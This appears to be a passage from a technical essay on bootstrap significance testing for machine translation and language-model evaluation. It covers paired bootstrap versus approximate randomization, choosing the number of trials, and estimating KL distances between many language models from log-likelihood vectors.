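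Koehn was not surprised by the error, because he expected one in 20 conclusions at the 95% level to be wrong. This is a common misreading of the level, which limits how often a comparison of two equally good systems produces a false conclusion. The share of conclusions that are false also depends on how large the real gaps are. For Portuguese and Danish on sets of 100 sentences, about 21 conclusions were right and 6 were wrong. Over all nine pairs of systems, conclusions at levels from 95% to 97.9% were right 98% of the time, but eight of the pairs had a gap of at least 1.5 points.

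Because either system can win, requiring a win in 95% of the trials will produce a false conclusion in about 10% of comparisons between equally good systems, 5% in each direction. Zhang and Vogel used a better rule, requiring the 95% percentile interval for the difference to exclude zero. One system must then win about 97.5% of the trials, which keeps the total rate of false conclusions near 5%.

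### Longer evaluation sets

Zhang and Vogel also measured how the interval narrows as the test set grows. Their data came from a 2002 evaluation of seven Chinese–English systems on 100 documents (878 sentences), with four reference translations each. For one system, they bootstrapped random subsets of the documents and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The table gives the BLEU interval as a percentage of the score and compares its width with the full set's.

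| Share of the set | Interval | Width relative to full set | Predicted by 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±13.5% | 3.09 | 3.16 |
| 20% | ±9.6% | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| 50% | ±6.1% | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 80% | ±4.8% | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 100% | ±4.4% | 1 | 1 |

The system's score was 18.4, so ±4.4% is about 0.8 BLEU points. Zhang and Vogel summarized the pattern in a rule of thumb that doubling the test data narrows the interval by 30%, and 1 − 1/√2 is indeed 29%. (They also found that the interval hardly changes beyond 2,000 trials.)

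This is good evidence that BLEU, despite its ratios and products, behaves much like an average on sets of 90 sentences or more. It is weaker evidence about the real sampling error, because the bootstrap interval of a smoothly varying statistic narrows this way whether or not the sentences are independent.

Koehn's detection rates are a better check, because they come from separate evaluation sets. His test reaches a conclusion when the observed lead is more than about 1.645 standard errors. If the lead is normally distributed, the chance of this is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below (true gap/standard error) − 1.645. A standard error of 0.985 points on 300 sentences reproduces his 65% detection rate for Spanish and Danish. All the other rates follow if the standard error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of sentences, and is the same for Portuguese and Danish.

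| Sentences per set | Number of sets | Spanish over Danish, observed | Predicted | Portuguese over Danish, observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 31% | 32% | 7% | 9% |
| 300 | 100 | 65% | 65% (fitted) | 12% | 13% |
| 600 | 50 | 96% | 89% | 10% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 48% |

The agreement is close in rows with many sets and worse in those with only 50 or 10. By the same calculation, detecting a half-point lead with 80% probability requires about 7,200 sentences.

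Extra reference translations also narrow the interval, but by less. Zhang and Vogel's interval was ±5.4% of the BLEU score with one reference and ±4.4% with four. They concluded that money is better spent on more sentences with fewer references. They also noticed that better systems tend to have narrower intervals, but only because the interval is divided by the score. In BLEU points, the interval was wider for the strongest system (about ±0.9) than for the weakest (about ±0.5).

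### Centring the resampled difference

Many researchers want a p-value, the probability of seeing a lead at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equally good. Bootstrap values do not provide this directly because they scatter around the observed lead rather than zero. If A leads by 0.5 points, about half of the trials will show a lead above 0.5, however strong the evidence is.

Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, explain the correction. They subtract the observed lead from every bootstrap value, so that the values centre on zero. The p-value is then the fraction of values that still exceed the observed lead, which is the same as the fraction of trials in which A leads by more than twice the observed lead. If the observed lead is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.3, the p-value is the fraction of trials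 above 1.0, about 0.048.

Koehn counted the trials that the leading system lost, whereas the corrected method counts the trials in which it led by more than twice the observed lead. The two counts agree when the bootstrap values are symmetric around the observed lead and differ when the values are skewed. The correction assumes that the bootstrap values average to the observed lead, which is exactly true in expectation for a mean and approximately true for BLEU.

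The centring objection is correct for p-values, and a program that compares uncentred bootstrap differences with the observed lead is wrong. The objection matters little for Koehn's procedure, which counts the trials that the leading system loses. On a few thousand sentences, this count is close to the number of centred differences that reach the observed lead.

### Approximate randomization

Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, made a more serious charge, that the bootstrap too often finds differences where none exist. They preferred a test called approximate randomization:

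1. Compute the difference between the two systems' scores.
2. For each sentence, toss a coin and, on heads, swap the two systems' stored counts.
3. Recompute the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the difference, in either direction, is at least as large as the original one.

If the systems are equally good, which one produced which translation doesn't matter, so the original difference should look like a typical shuffled one. The test doesn't assume that the sentences represent a larger population. But it gives no confidence interval for the difference, and Riezler and Maxwell acknowledge that it doesn't support inferences about the population.

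They built six variants of a translation system that used different but redundant features, and treated them as equivalent. They then compared the first with each of the others using the NIST metric, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to informative n-grams. The bootstrap p-values were about half as large as those from approximate randomization.

Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, traced the bootstrap test's smaller p-values to the published procedure, which takes the absolute value of each bootstrap difference before subtracting the mean. This in effect discards the trials below the mean, so the bootstrap test counted one tail of the distribution while approximate randomization counted two. Doubling the bootstrap p-values makes the two tests comparable.

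| Systems compared | Approximate randomization | Bootstrap, as published | Bootstrap, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

The difference between the methods disappears. Another weakness of the experiment is that approximate randomization also gave p-values of 0.05 or less in four of the five comparisons, which is odd for equivalent systems. All five comparisons share system 1, which may have differed slightly from the rest.

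Approximate randomization is more conservative than the bootstrap, as Riezler and Maxwell said, but for a plain average the difference is trivial. Swapping the scores on text i turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, so the shuffled gap has variance (1/N²) Σ dᵢ². The bootstrap variance, (1/N²) Σ (dᵢ − g)², is smaller by g²/N. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions and a gap of 3 points, the standard error is 1.140 points for approximate randomization and 1.136 points for the bootstrap.

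The warning is justified for small test sets. When answers are scored right or wrong, swapping the two models' scores on an item changes the gap only if the models disagree on that item. Approximate randomization is therefore a simulated version of McNemar's test, which is stricter than the bootstrap when there are few disagreements.

Graham and colleagues then compared the tests on real systems from a 2012 translation competition. They collected 82,100 human ratings of how well translations preserved meaning and 62,400 of fluency, and used these to decide which system in each pair, if either, was significantly better. They tried Koehn's test, the centred bootstrap and approximate randomization with four automatic metrics. With BLEU at the 5% level, all three tests reached the same conclusions, which matched those from the human ratings in 53 of 66 Spanish–English pairs and 34 of 55 English–Spanish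 pairs. Across all metrics and thresholds, the tests never differed by more than two conclusions.

The 62% agreement for English–Spanish is poor. Graham and colleagues compare it with a coin toss, which is a little harsh, since the human ratings also contain sampling error and "no difference" was a possible verdict. But they are right that no significance test can make up for a flawed metric. Any bootstrap error for BLEU describes how the score would vary on other sentences, not whether BLEU rewards better translations.

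Riezler and Maxwell's remaining objection, about multiple comparisons, still holds. Comparing 15 systems with each other takes 105 tests. If all the systems were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁵, or 99.5%. Tests that share systems are not independent, so 99.5% is only a rough guide, but there would still be about five false findings on average. Riezler and Maxwell recommend a stricter threshold for each test.

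### Which gaps turn out to be significant

Translation researchers had a rule of thumb that a gain of about 0.5 BLEU points was significant. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested such rules by bootstrapping every pair of 31 systems on 2,034 German sentences from a 2010 competition. To save time, they drew one set of bootstrap samples and reused it for every pair. Reusing the samples correlates the simulation errors of different comparisons, so they drew enough samples to make those errors negligible.

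Each threshold is the gain that 95% of the system pairs with p-values close to 0.05 fell below. Reading notes from ÚFAL, a linguistics institute in Prague, give the thresholds as 0.37 BLEU points for unrelated systems and 0.28 for related ones. So the rule of thumb was reasonable for this test set, but it depends on the number of sentences. Scaled by 1/√N, where N is that number, the 0.37 threshold becomes about 0.75 on 500 sentences.

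Systems from the same research group often reached significance with smaller gains. In his lecture slides *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*, O'Connor (2018) asks whether the researchers caused this or paired testing was working correctly. Pairing is enough to explain it, because the scores of related systems are more strongly correlated. This may also be why Koehn's systems needed larger gaps. His standard error of 0.985 on 300 sentences corresponds to a significance threshold of about 0.6 points on 2,034 sentences. His systems translated from different languages, so they probably had fewer difficult sentences in common, although the texts differed too.

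Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested how often a lead with a p-value near 0.05 identifies the better system, using parsers, which are programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. They treated the 24,000 sentences of the Brown corpus as the population and repeatedly drew sets of 1,600 from it. In 92% of the 942 comparisons with p-values between 0.04 and 0.06, the leading parser was also better on the whole corpus. They then took 58 pairs of parsers with similar p-values on a section of Wall Street Journal text. The leading parser also led on a neighbouring section in 83% of cases, but on the Brown corpus in only 48%, no better than chance. The sampling error applies only to the population the sentences come from, and the Brown corpus, a mixed collection, is a different population from a newspaper.

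On a large enough test set, a trivial gain can be statistically significant. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post about translation research, calls it "laughably easy" to get significant results with the bootstrap. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, recommends reporting the confidence interval for the difference, which researchers in language technology seldom do. In one of his examples, a classifier of laptop reviews leads another by almost 5 points of accuracy, with an interval from 1.3 to 8 points. Reporting only that the difference is significant would hide the possibility that the lead is barely worth having.

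### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Koehn's test is still easy to run because sacreBLEU, a widely used program for computing BLEU, includes both the paired bootstrap and approximate randomization. The bootstrap is less necessary for newer metrics such as COMET, a neural network that predicts human ratings and scores each sentence separately. evaluatio, a small evaluation library, resamples those scores directly, but if a system's overall score is the mean of its sentence scores, the paired formula for an accuracy gap works just as well.

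Major translation competitions now rely on human judgment for their main results. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compared 60 systems. Professional annotators did most of the human evaluation, which covered half of the 30 language pairs, by marking the errors in each translation. The texts were whole documents of several paragraphs, which makes it harder to justify treating sentences as independent draws.

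The organizers still used automatic scores to decide which systems the annotators saw. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) explains that the budget covered about 18 systems per language pair. The organizers picked the top eight "constrained" systems by automatic score, and then the best of the remaining systems. For the systems left out, the automatic ranking was the official result. Sampling error therefore matters at the cut-off, where the last system admitted and the first one excluded may differ by less than one standard error.

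Human scores have sampling error too. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) tests differences between human ratings with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which treats the two groups of scores as independent. When both groups cover the same texts, this loses the advantage of pairing. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators score several translations at once. If the translations are of the same text, the scores are paired, and an annotator's strictness also largely cancels out of the difference between them.

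Resampling cannot detect bias that the reference translations introduce into BLEU. WMT (2026) warned that some language pairs in its 2026 metrics competition would probably have no references, and that the others would have machine translations that people had edited or that people or programs had selected. BLEU can't be computed without a reference, and if the reference is an edited machine translation, BLEU will tend to favour systems that resemble the one that produced the draft. Every resampled test set uses the same references, so this advantage appears in all the trials and adds nothing to the standard error.

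## How many bootstrap trials are enough

Two people who bootstrap the same BLEU score get slightly different intervals, because their programs draw different sentences. Zhang and Vogel measured this variation on the Chinese–English system from the previous section, which scored 18.4 BLEU points. For each of several values of B, they built the 95% percentile interval 5,000 times and computed the standard deviation of its lower end. The table gives that standard deviation as a fraction of the system's score, alongside the value predicted by a rule derived below.

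| Trials (B) | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.0059 |
| 500 | 0.0027 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| 2,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

With 100 trials, the typical error in the lower end of the interval was 0.0060, which is 0.6% of the score, or 0.11 BLEU points. The lower end was about 4.3% below the score, so the error was about a seventh of that distance. With 10,000 trials, the error was a tenth as large. All of this error comes from the simulation. The average width of the interval, which reflects the choice of sentences, was the same at 100 trials as at 10,000.

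### Two rules for the simulation error

The B bootstrap values are a random sample from the ideal bootstrap distribution, so standard sampling theory applies to them, with B as the sample size.

Take the standard error first. If the ideal distribution is a bell curve with variance σ², and the B values have variance v, then (B − 1)v/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has variance 2(B − 1), so the ratio v/σ² has a standard deviation of about √(2/B). Taking a square root halves a small relative error, so

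relative simulation error of the standard error ≈ 1/√(2B).

The relative error in the bootstrap standard error from using a finite number of trials is about 14% at 25 trials, 7% at 100 (the number used for the model distances in the next section), 5% at 200, 2.5% at 800 and 0.7% at 10,000. These figures assume that the bootstrap distribution is a bell curve. If its tails are heavier or lighter, the error is √((2 + γ)/(4B)), where B is the number of trials and γ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a bell curve. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, γ is about 0.005, so its effect is negligible.

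For the end of a percentile interval, let q be the ideal 2.5% point. Each trial has a 2.5% chance of falling below q, so the share of trials below q has a standard deviation of √(0.025 × 0.975/B), or 0.156/√B. Dividing by the height of the distribution at q converts an error in the share into a distance. A bell curve has a height of 0.0584 per standard error at that point, so

simulation error of an interval end ≈ 2.67/√B standard errors.

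Zhang and Vogel's interval extended about 4.3% to either side, so the standard error is 2.2% of the score. The predicted column in the table is 2.67/√B times 2.2%.

Another interval extends 1.96 bootstrap standard errors to either side of the observed statistic. Its ends have a simulation error of 1.96/√(2B) ≈ 1.39/√B standard errors. The percentile interval needs 3.7 times as many trials to be equally stable, because each of its ends depends on the few most extreme trials. The standard-error interval is the better choice when each trial takes a lot of computation and the bootstrap values are roughly normally distributed.

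The second rule is inaccurate for skewed statistics. Hesterberg bootstrapped the mean of 23 telephone repair times, which include some very long ones, and got a percentile interval from 10.09 to 25.40 hours with 10,000 trials. The rule gives a simulation error of 0.106 at both ends. The actual errors were 0.066 at the lower end and 0.141 at the upper end, where the distribution has a long thin tail. To measure these errors, Hesterberg drew 10,000 values with replacement from the 10,000 bootstrap values, found the interval's ends, repeated this, and took the standard deviation of each end. This takes little compute because it never recomputes the original statistic.

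### Why many programs run 999 trials

In Zhang and Vogel's averages over 5,000 runs, the interval ran from −4.28% to +4.32% of the score with 10,000 trials and from −4.50% to +4.11% with 100 trials. The two intervals have almost the same width, but the one from 100 trials is about 0.2 percentage points lower, which is too large a difference to be chance after 5,000 runs.

The shift probably came from how the program counted. If it put the ends of the interval at positions 2.5 and 97.5 in a sorted list of 100 values, the lower end was 2.5 places from the bottom and the upper end 3.5 places from the top, which would produce almost exactly the reported shift. Counting 0.025 × (B + 1) places in from each end treats both ends alike. With B = 999, this gives the 25th value from the bottom and the 25th from the top, with no interpolation. With a few thousand trials, the difference between the two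 methods is negligible.

Hall (1986) proved in *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval* that the studentized bootstrap keeps its coverage accuracy at a small, fixed B as long as the nominal coverage is a multiple of 1/(B + 1). For a 95% interval, 39 trials would be enough, with the smallest and largest values as the ends. But Hall also found that a small B can lengthen the intervals. The extremes of 39 draws from a normal distribution lie on average 2.15 standard errors from the centre, compared with 1.96 for the ideal interval.

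Hesterberg gives a good reason not to rely on coverage when choosing the number of trials. With few trials, some intervals are too short and others too long, and the errors roughly balance. He compares this to tossing a coin and computing a 96% interval on heads and a 94% interval on tails. The coverage averages 95%, but the endpoints depend on the coin as well as the data.

### Twenty-five trials or 10,000

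Hesterberg summarizes Efron and Robert Tibshirani's 1993 textbook as recommending 200 trials, or even 25, for a standard error and 1,000 for a confidence interval. The statistics program Stata runs 50 by default, and according to its manual, 50 to 200 are generally adequate for standard errors. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use.

The low figures come from counting all the uncertainty in the bootstrap standard error, including the part that comes from the sample. *The complete experiment problem of pseudoscalar meson photoproduction* (2020), a particle-physics study, sets out the argument. The two parts add as squares:

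(total relative error)² = c² + 1/(2B),

where c is the relative error that would remain with unlimited trials. In Efron and Gong's experiment with 14 pairs of numbers, c was 0.063/0.218, or 29%. For the gap between two models on 1,000 questions, c is only about 4%, because another 1,000 questions would produce a similar number of disagreements.

| Trials (B) | Simulation error | Total error, 14 pairs | Total error, 1,000 questions |
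|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14.1% | 32% | 14.7% |
| 100 | 7.1% | 30% | 8.2% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 29% | 6.4% |
| 800 | 2.5% | 29% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 29% | 4.1% |

With 14 pairs, 25 trials are nearly as good as 10,000, but with 1,000 questions, 25 trials more than triple the error and 200 increase it by half. The old advice therefore suits small samples but is too low for most benchmarks, even by its own standard. The part of the error that comes from the trials is 1/√(2B). If the per-text differences follow a bell curve, c is 1/√(2N), so the two parts are equal when there are as many trials as texts.

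Hesterberg rejects the standard itself. He wants two analysts of the same data to agree, so he counts only the variability that the random draws add. Suppose one translation system leads another by exactly two standard errors, so that the ideal 95% interval excludes zero by only 0.04 standard errors. By the 2.67/√B rule, about a third of runs with 1,000 trials would give an interval that includes zero, as would 7% of runs with 10,000 trials and almost none with 100,000. With too few trials, researchers with the same translations could publish opposite conclusions, and an unscrupulous one could rerun the program until it gave the preferred result.

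When comparing language models, the stronger argument for running many bootstrap trials is that simulation error differs from run to run. The sample's own error is usually larger, but everyone who uses the same evaluation set shares it.

### How the tolerance sets the number

Under the conditional standard, the remaining question is how close to the ideal bootstrap one wants to be. To have a 95% chance that the standard error is within 5% of its ideal value,

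B = (1.96/0.05)²/2 = 768.

This is where a common recommendation of about 800 trials comes from. The same tolerance sounds looser when stated for the variance (the square of the standard error), where it is about 10%.

Andrews and Buchinsky (1997), in *On the Number of Bootstrap Repetitions for Bootstrap Standard Errors*, built a three-step method on this idea:

1. Choose a tolerance and a probability of meeting it, assume a bell curve, and calculate a first value of B.
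2. Run that many trials and measure the excess kurtosis of the results.
3. Recalculate B with the measured kurtosis, and run the extra trials if the new value is higher.

Poi (2004), in *From the help desk*, applied the method to a regression of fuel economy on data for 74 cars. He wanted a 99% chance that each standard error would be within 5% of the ideal, which gave a first value of 1,326 trials. The bootstrap values had slightly heavy tails, so the revised figure was 1,454, and he ran another 128. (Anyone programming this from Poi's article should note that his formula for the kurtosis has a square root in the denominator where a square belongs.)

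The method also gives the number of trials needed for the ends of intervals. For a bell curve, about 2,850 trials give a 95% chance that an end falls within 5% of its ideal distance from the estimate, which is 3.7 times as many as needed for the standard error.

Hesterberg's tolerance is tighter. He wants a 95% chance that the true share of the distribution beyond the interval's end is between 2.25% and 2.75%. This requires

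1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975/B) ≤ 0.0025,

so B must be at least 14,982. In terms of distance, he allows the end to move by only about 2.2% of its distance from the estimate. Tightening 5% to 2.2% multiplies the number of trials by about five, which accounts for the whole difference between 2,850 and 15,000. For an interval built from the bootstrap standard error, he calculates that about 5,000 trials are enough. His recommendation of 10,000 is a compromise, and he advises running more when the result is borderline.

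### Why trials are cheap

If the per-text scores are saved, 10,000 BLEU trials on 2,000 sentences take a few seconds at most. Trials for an accuracy gap take even less computation, because a program can draw the numbers of A-only, B-only and neutral questions directly from the multinomial distribution instead of drawing 1,000 questions one by one.

Low recommendations often come from fields where each trial takes more computation. The particle-physics study refitted an elaborate model to every resampled data set and typically used about 300 trials. It also warned against a very large B because the random number generator might start to repeat. This is no longer a concern, since 10,000 trials on 2,000 sentences use 20 million random numbers and modern generators repeat only after more than 10³⁸.

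*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) describes a company's platform for online experiments, where the data are large enough that computing costs matter. The team chose 500 to 1,000 trials, which kept the error in the estimated standard error below 5%. The formula for a normal distribution gives 3.2% for 500 trials and 2.2% for 1,000, so the choice left some room for data that don't fit that distribution.

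In a double bootstrap, each outer trial runs its own bootstrap, so 500 outer trials with 200 inner trials each require computing the statistic 100,000 times. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) chose the number of inner trials with a pilot study that tried seven values from 50 to 1,000. It accepted an inner simulation error of up to 14% of the outer spread. Because independent errors add as squares, an error of that size increases the final standard deviation by only about 1% (√(1 + 0.14²) ≈ 1.01).

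### Tests and small p-values

A bootstrap p-value is a proportion of the B trials, so its simulation error is √(p(1 − p)/B). Near p = 0.05, this is 0.007 with 1,000 trials and 0.002 with 10,000. Small p-values need many more trials because few trials land in the tail. Keeping the simulation error to about a tenth of the p-value takes roughly 100/p trials, which is 2,000 at p = 0.05, 10,000 at 0.01 and 100,000 at 0.001.

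The number of trials matters when there are many comparisons. Comparing 15 translation systems gives 105 pairs, and dividing the 5% level by 105 gives a threshold of 0.00048. For permutation tests, Hesterberg advises adding 1 to both the number of extreme trials and the total so that the p-value is never zero. If the same is done here, the smallest possible p-value with 1,000 trials is 1/1,001, so no lead could pass the threshold, however large. Estimating a p-value near the threshold to within a tenth of its value takes about 210,000 trials.

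Too few trials also make a test less likely to detect a real difference. Davidson and MacKinnon, in *Bootstrap Tests*, simulated a case in which the ideal test would detect a difference 62% of the time at the 1% level, but a test with 99 trials detected it only 50% of the time. At that level, 99 trials give a significant result only if none of them is more extreme than the observed statistic. If the ideal p-value is 0.005, this happens with probability 0.995⁹⁹, or 61%. In their simulations, keeping the drop in detection rate to about one percentage point took at least 399 trials at the 5% level and 1,499 at the 1% level.

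They also proposed a procedure that runs more trials only when the result is still in doubt. It starts with 99 trials and checks whether the ideal p-value could plausibly be on the other side of the chosen level. If it could, the procedure roughly doubles the number of trials, to 199, 399 and so on up to 12,799. For example, if the ideal p-value were 0.05, there would be only a 0.6% chance that none of the 99 trials gave a result more extreme than the observed one, so seeing none is already fairly convincing evidence that the ideal p-value is below 0.05.

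In one set of simulations, the ideal test detected the difference about 75% of the time. The stepwise procedure used 1,974 trials on average and led to a different conclusion from the ideal test in 0.85% of cases. Using a fixed 1,999 trials led to a different conclusion in 2.1% of cases. Andrews and Buchinsky's method, set to a 10% tolerance, used 10,279 trials on average and led to a different conclusion in 1.1% of cases.

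Davidson and MacKinnon conclude that their procedure is much better than Andrews and Buchinsky's, and I agree for yes-or-no decisions. But the comparison is a little unfair, because Andrews and Buchinsky's method is meant to give an accurate p-value everywhere, including far from the threshold. Language-model researchers usually want to report the p-value, and their bootstrap trials take little compute, so a large fixed B is simpler.

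### Choosing B by purpose

The table gives reasonable numbers for statistics whose bootstrap values are close to a bell curve.

| Result to report | Simulation error | First look | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1/√(2B) of its value | 200 | 1,000 |
| End of a 95% percentile interval | 2.67/√B standard errors | 999 | 9,999 |
| p-value | √(p(1 − p)/B) | 999 | 9,999 or 100/p, whichever is larger |

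When the per-text scores are already on disk, one can skip the first look:

1. Choose the random seed before seeing any results, and run 9,999 trials.
2. Bootstrap the 9,999 values to find the simulation error of each number that will appear in the paper.
3. If an interval end is within two simulation errors of zero, or a p-value within two of its threshold, run four times as many trials, which halves the simulation error.
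4. Report B alongside the interval.

On small sets of right-or-wrong questions, the ends of a percentile interval move in whole steps, so the simulation error is often exactly zero and occasionally a full step. If it takes 100,000 trials to determine whether the interval includes zero, the result is borderline, and readers learn more from the interval than from whether the difference is called significant.

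## Kullback–Leibler distances between 1,018 language models

Accuracy and BLEU measure how well a model does a task. Two models with the same accuracy can still write very different texts, and the usual measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A language model gives every possible text x a probability. If pᵢ(x) and pⱼ(x) are the probabilities under models i and j, then

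KL(i, j) = the average of log pᵢ(x) − log pⱼ(x) over the texts that model i writes.

The divergence is zero when the models agree on every probability. In data compression, it is the extra length needed to encode model i's texts with a code designed for model j instead of model i.

To estimate the Kullback–Leibler distance between two language models directly, one model has to write thousands of texts and the other has to score them. With 1,018 models, this has to be done for 517,653 pairs. In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) instead have every model score the same 10,000 texts once. The distance between two models is then an average over texts, so the bootstrap can estimate its sampling error.

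### From log-likelihoods to distances

A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The log-likelihood ℓᵢ(x) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is negative, and closer to zero when the text is more predictable for the model. Each model gets a vector of 10,000 log-likelihoods, one per text. Computing this vector takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters.

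The texts came from a version of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, that excludes five categories of copyrighted material. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues cut its first million documents into chunks of 1,024 bytes, discarded those under 256 bytes, and drew 10,000 of the remaining 5.7 million at random. The sample includes 2,353 chunks of web pages, 1,763 of biomedical articles, 925 from the code-hosting site GitHub and 22 of emails from the company Enron. The models were 1,000 popular open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, mostly from before mid-2024, and 18 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

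To compare two models, one first subtracts each model's average log-likelihood from its vector. For text s, the remaining difference is

δₛ = (ℓᵢ(xₛ) − mean of ℓᵢ) − (ℓⱼ(xₛ) − mean of ℓⱼ),

and the approximation is

2 KL(i, j) ≈ (1/N) Σ δₛ².

The right-hand side is the variance, across texts, of the difference in log-likelihood. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues also subtract the average over all models from each text's column, which puts an "average model" at the centre of their map. The distances don't change, because this average cancels out of δₛ.

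### Why a variance approximates the divergence

Although the KL divergence is an average of log-likelihood differences, a variance approximates it because each model's probabilities must add up to one. Let p₀ be the distribution that produced the texts, dᵢ = log pᵢ − log p₀, and E the average over texts from p₀.

1. Since pᵢ = p₀ × e^(dᵢ) and pᵢ adds up to one, E[e^(dᵢ)] = 1. For small dᵢ, e^(dᵢ) ≈ 1 + dᵢ + dᵢ²/2, so E[dᵢ] ≈ −½ E[dᵢ²].
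2. An average over model i's own texts is an average over p₀ with weights e^(dᵢ). So KL(i, j) = E[e^(dᵢ)(dᵢ − dⱼ)] ≈ E[dᵢ − dⱼ] + E[dᵢ(dᵢ − dⱼ)].
3. Substituting the result of step 1 gives ½ E[dⱼ²] − ½ E[dᵢ²] + E[dᵢ²] − E[dᵢdⱼ], which is ½ E[(dᵢ − dⱼ)²].

The difference dᵢ − dⱼ equals ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ. By step 1, its mean is of order d², so the squared mean is negligible and the mean square almost equals the variance.

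All of this requires both models to be close to the distribution of the texts. Strictly, the d values should be well under 1 nat (1.44 bits), but for most pairs of models they are far larger. The estimated divergence between DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model and its chat version is 245 nats per text, or 0.36 bits per byte. The standard deviation of δ is therefore √(2 × 245), or 22 nats, so the two probabilities of a text typically differ by a factor of billions even after centring.

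The relation can hold at larger distances if the log-likelihood differences over texts written by model i are normally distributed. Their mean must then be exactly half their variance, because pⱼ sums to one. The total difference for a chunk is roughly normal because it is the sum of small differences from a few hundred tokens. But the average difference also depends on the kind of text, and this variation breaks the relation. For example, a chat model may lose much more on code than on fiction.

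To check the approximation against data, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues took 287 models that split text into the same tokens and compared the squared distances with another estimate of the KL divergence, based on token probabilities. The correlation was 0.904. This is fairly weak support, because the other estimate is itself an approximation from log-likelihoods and tends to be too high. The squared distance is also the same in both directions, whereas the true divergence generally differs between i to j and j to i.

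Before centring, they raised the lowest 2% of all log-likelihoods, about 200,000 values, to a common floor. For 898 of the models, this floor was −1,495.9 nats. Without it, a few chunks on which one model fails badly would have a huge effect on the distance, because each δ is squared. Clipping makes the distances more stable but changes what they measure, and the bootstrap error applies to the clipped distance.

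### Estimating the error of a distance

*Likelihood Variance as Text Importance for Resampling Texts to Map Language Models* (Oyama, Kishino and colleagues, 2025) treats the 5,703,791 text chunks as the population. The sampling error of a distance is the per-text distance on the 10,000 sampled texts minus the per-text distance on all 5.7 million. Nobody has computed the population value. At ten minutes per 10,000 texts, scoring every chunk would take about four days for one 7-billion-parameter model, and there are 1,018 models.

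They used the bootstrap instead:

1. Draw 10,000 text numbers with replacement, and use the same numbers for every model.
2. Recompute the distance between every pair of models.
3. For each pair, subtract the observed distance, divide by the observed distance, and square the result.
4. Repeat this 100 times, average the squares over all trials and pairs, and take the square root.

For a single pair, the paper calls the average squared deviation before dividing the conditional mean squared error, and its square root the conditional error. The conditional error is used as an estimate of the unknown sampling error. Step 4 gives a typical relative error, so a result of 0.05 would mean that distances are typically off by 5%.

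With 100 trials, the simulation error for one pair is about 7% of that pair's standard error, as calculated earlier. If the relative error of a distance is 2%, the program will usually return a value between 1.7% and 2.3%. This is accurate enough for a plot, but no simulation is needed here.

### A formula for the conditional error

Oyama, Kishino and colleagues prove a formula for the variance of a resampled distance when text s has probability πₛ of being drawn. They use it to choose unequal probabilities, which the next section covers, but it also works for the ordinary bootstrap. Let D = Σ δₛ² be the observed squared distance and D* its value in a trial of n draws, rescaled to N texts. Then

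Var(D*) = (1/n) Σ δₛ⁴/πₛ − D²/n.

In the ordinary bootstrap, every πₛ is 1/N, so

Var(D*) = (N/n) Σ δₛ⁴ − D²/n.

Dividing by D² gives the squared relative error:

Var(D*)/D² = (1/n) × (N Σ δₛ⁴/(Σ δₛ²)² − 1).

The fraction N Σ δₛ⁴/(Σ δₛ²)² is the average fourth power of δ divided by the square of its average second power. Since δ has mean zero, this is its kurtosis k, which is 3 for a bell curve (the excess kurtosis of the previous section is k − 3). So, for n = N,

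relative error = √((k − 1)/N).

With 10,000 texts, the relative error is 1.4% if k is 3 and 7% if k is 50. The size of the distance cancels out, so the relative error can be just as small for two distant models as for two close ones.

This is the formula for the accuracy gap again, with δₛ² in place of the difference in score.

The formula also has no simulation error and takes much less computation than simulation. Expanding (a − b)⁴ reduces the sums of fourth powers for all 517,653 pairs to two matrix products, while 100 trials need 100 products of the same size.

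The squared relative error of a pair is (k − 1)/N, so its average over all pairs depends only on the mean kurtosis. Suppose 99% of pairs have a kurtosis of 5 and 1% have a kurtosis of 2,000. The relative error is then 2% for the first group and 45% for the second, but the reported figure would be 4.9%, which fits neither. A median over pairs, or a separate figure for each pair, would be more useful.

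### How a few texts can dominate

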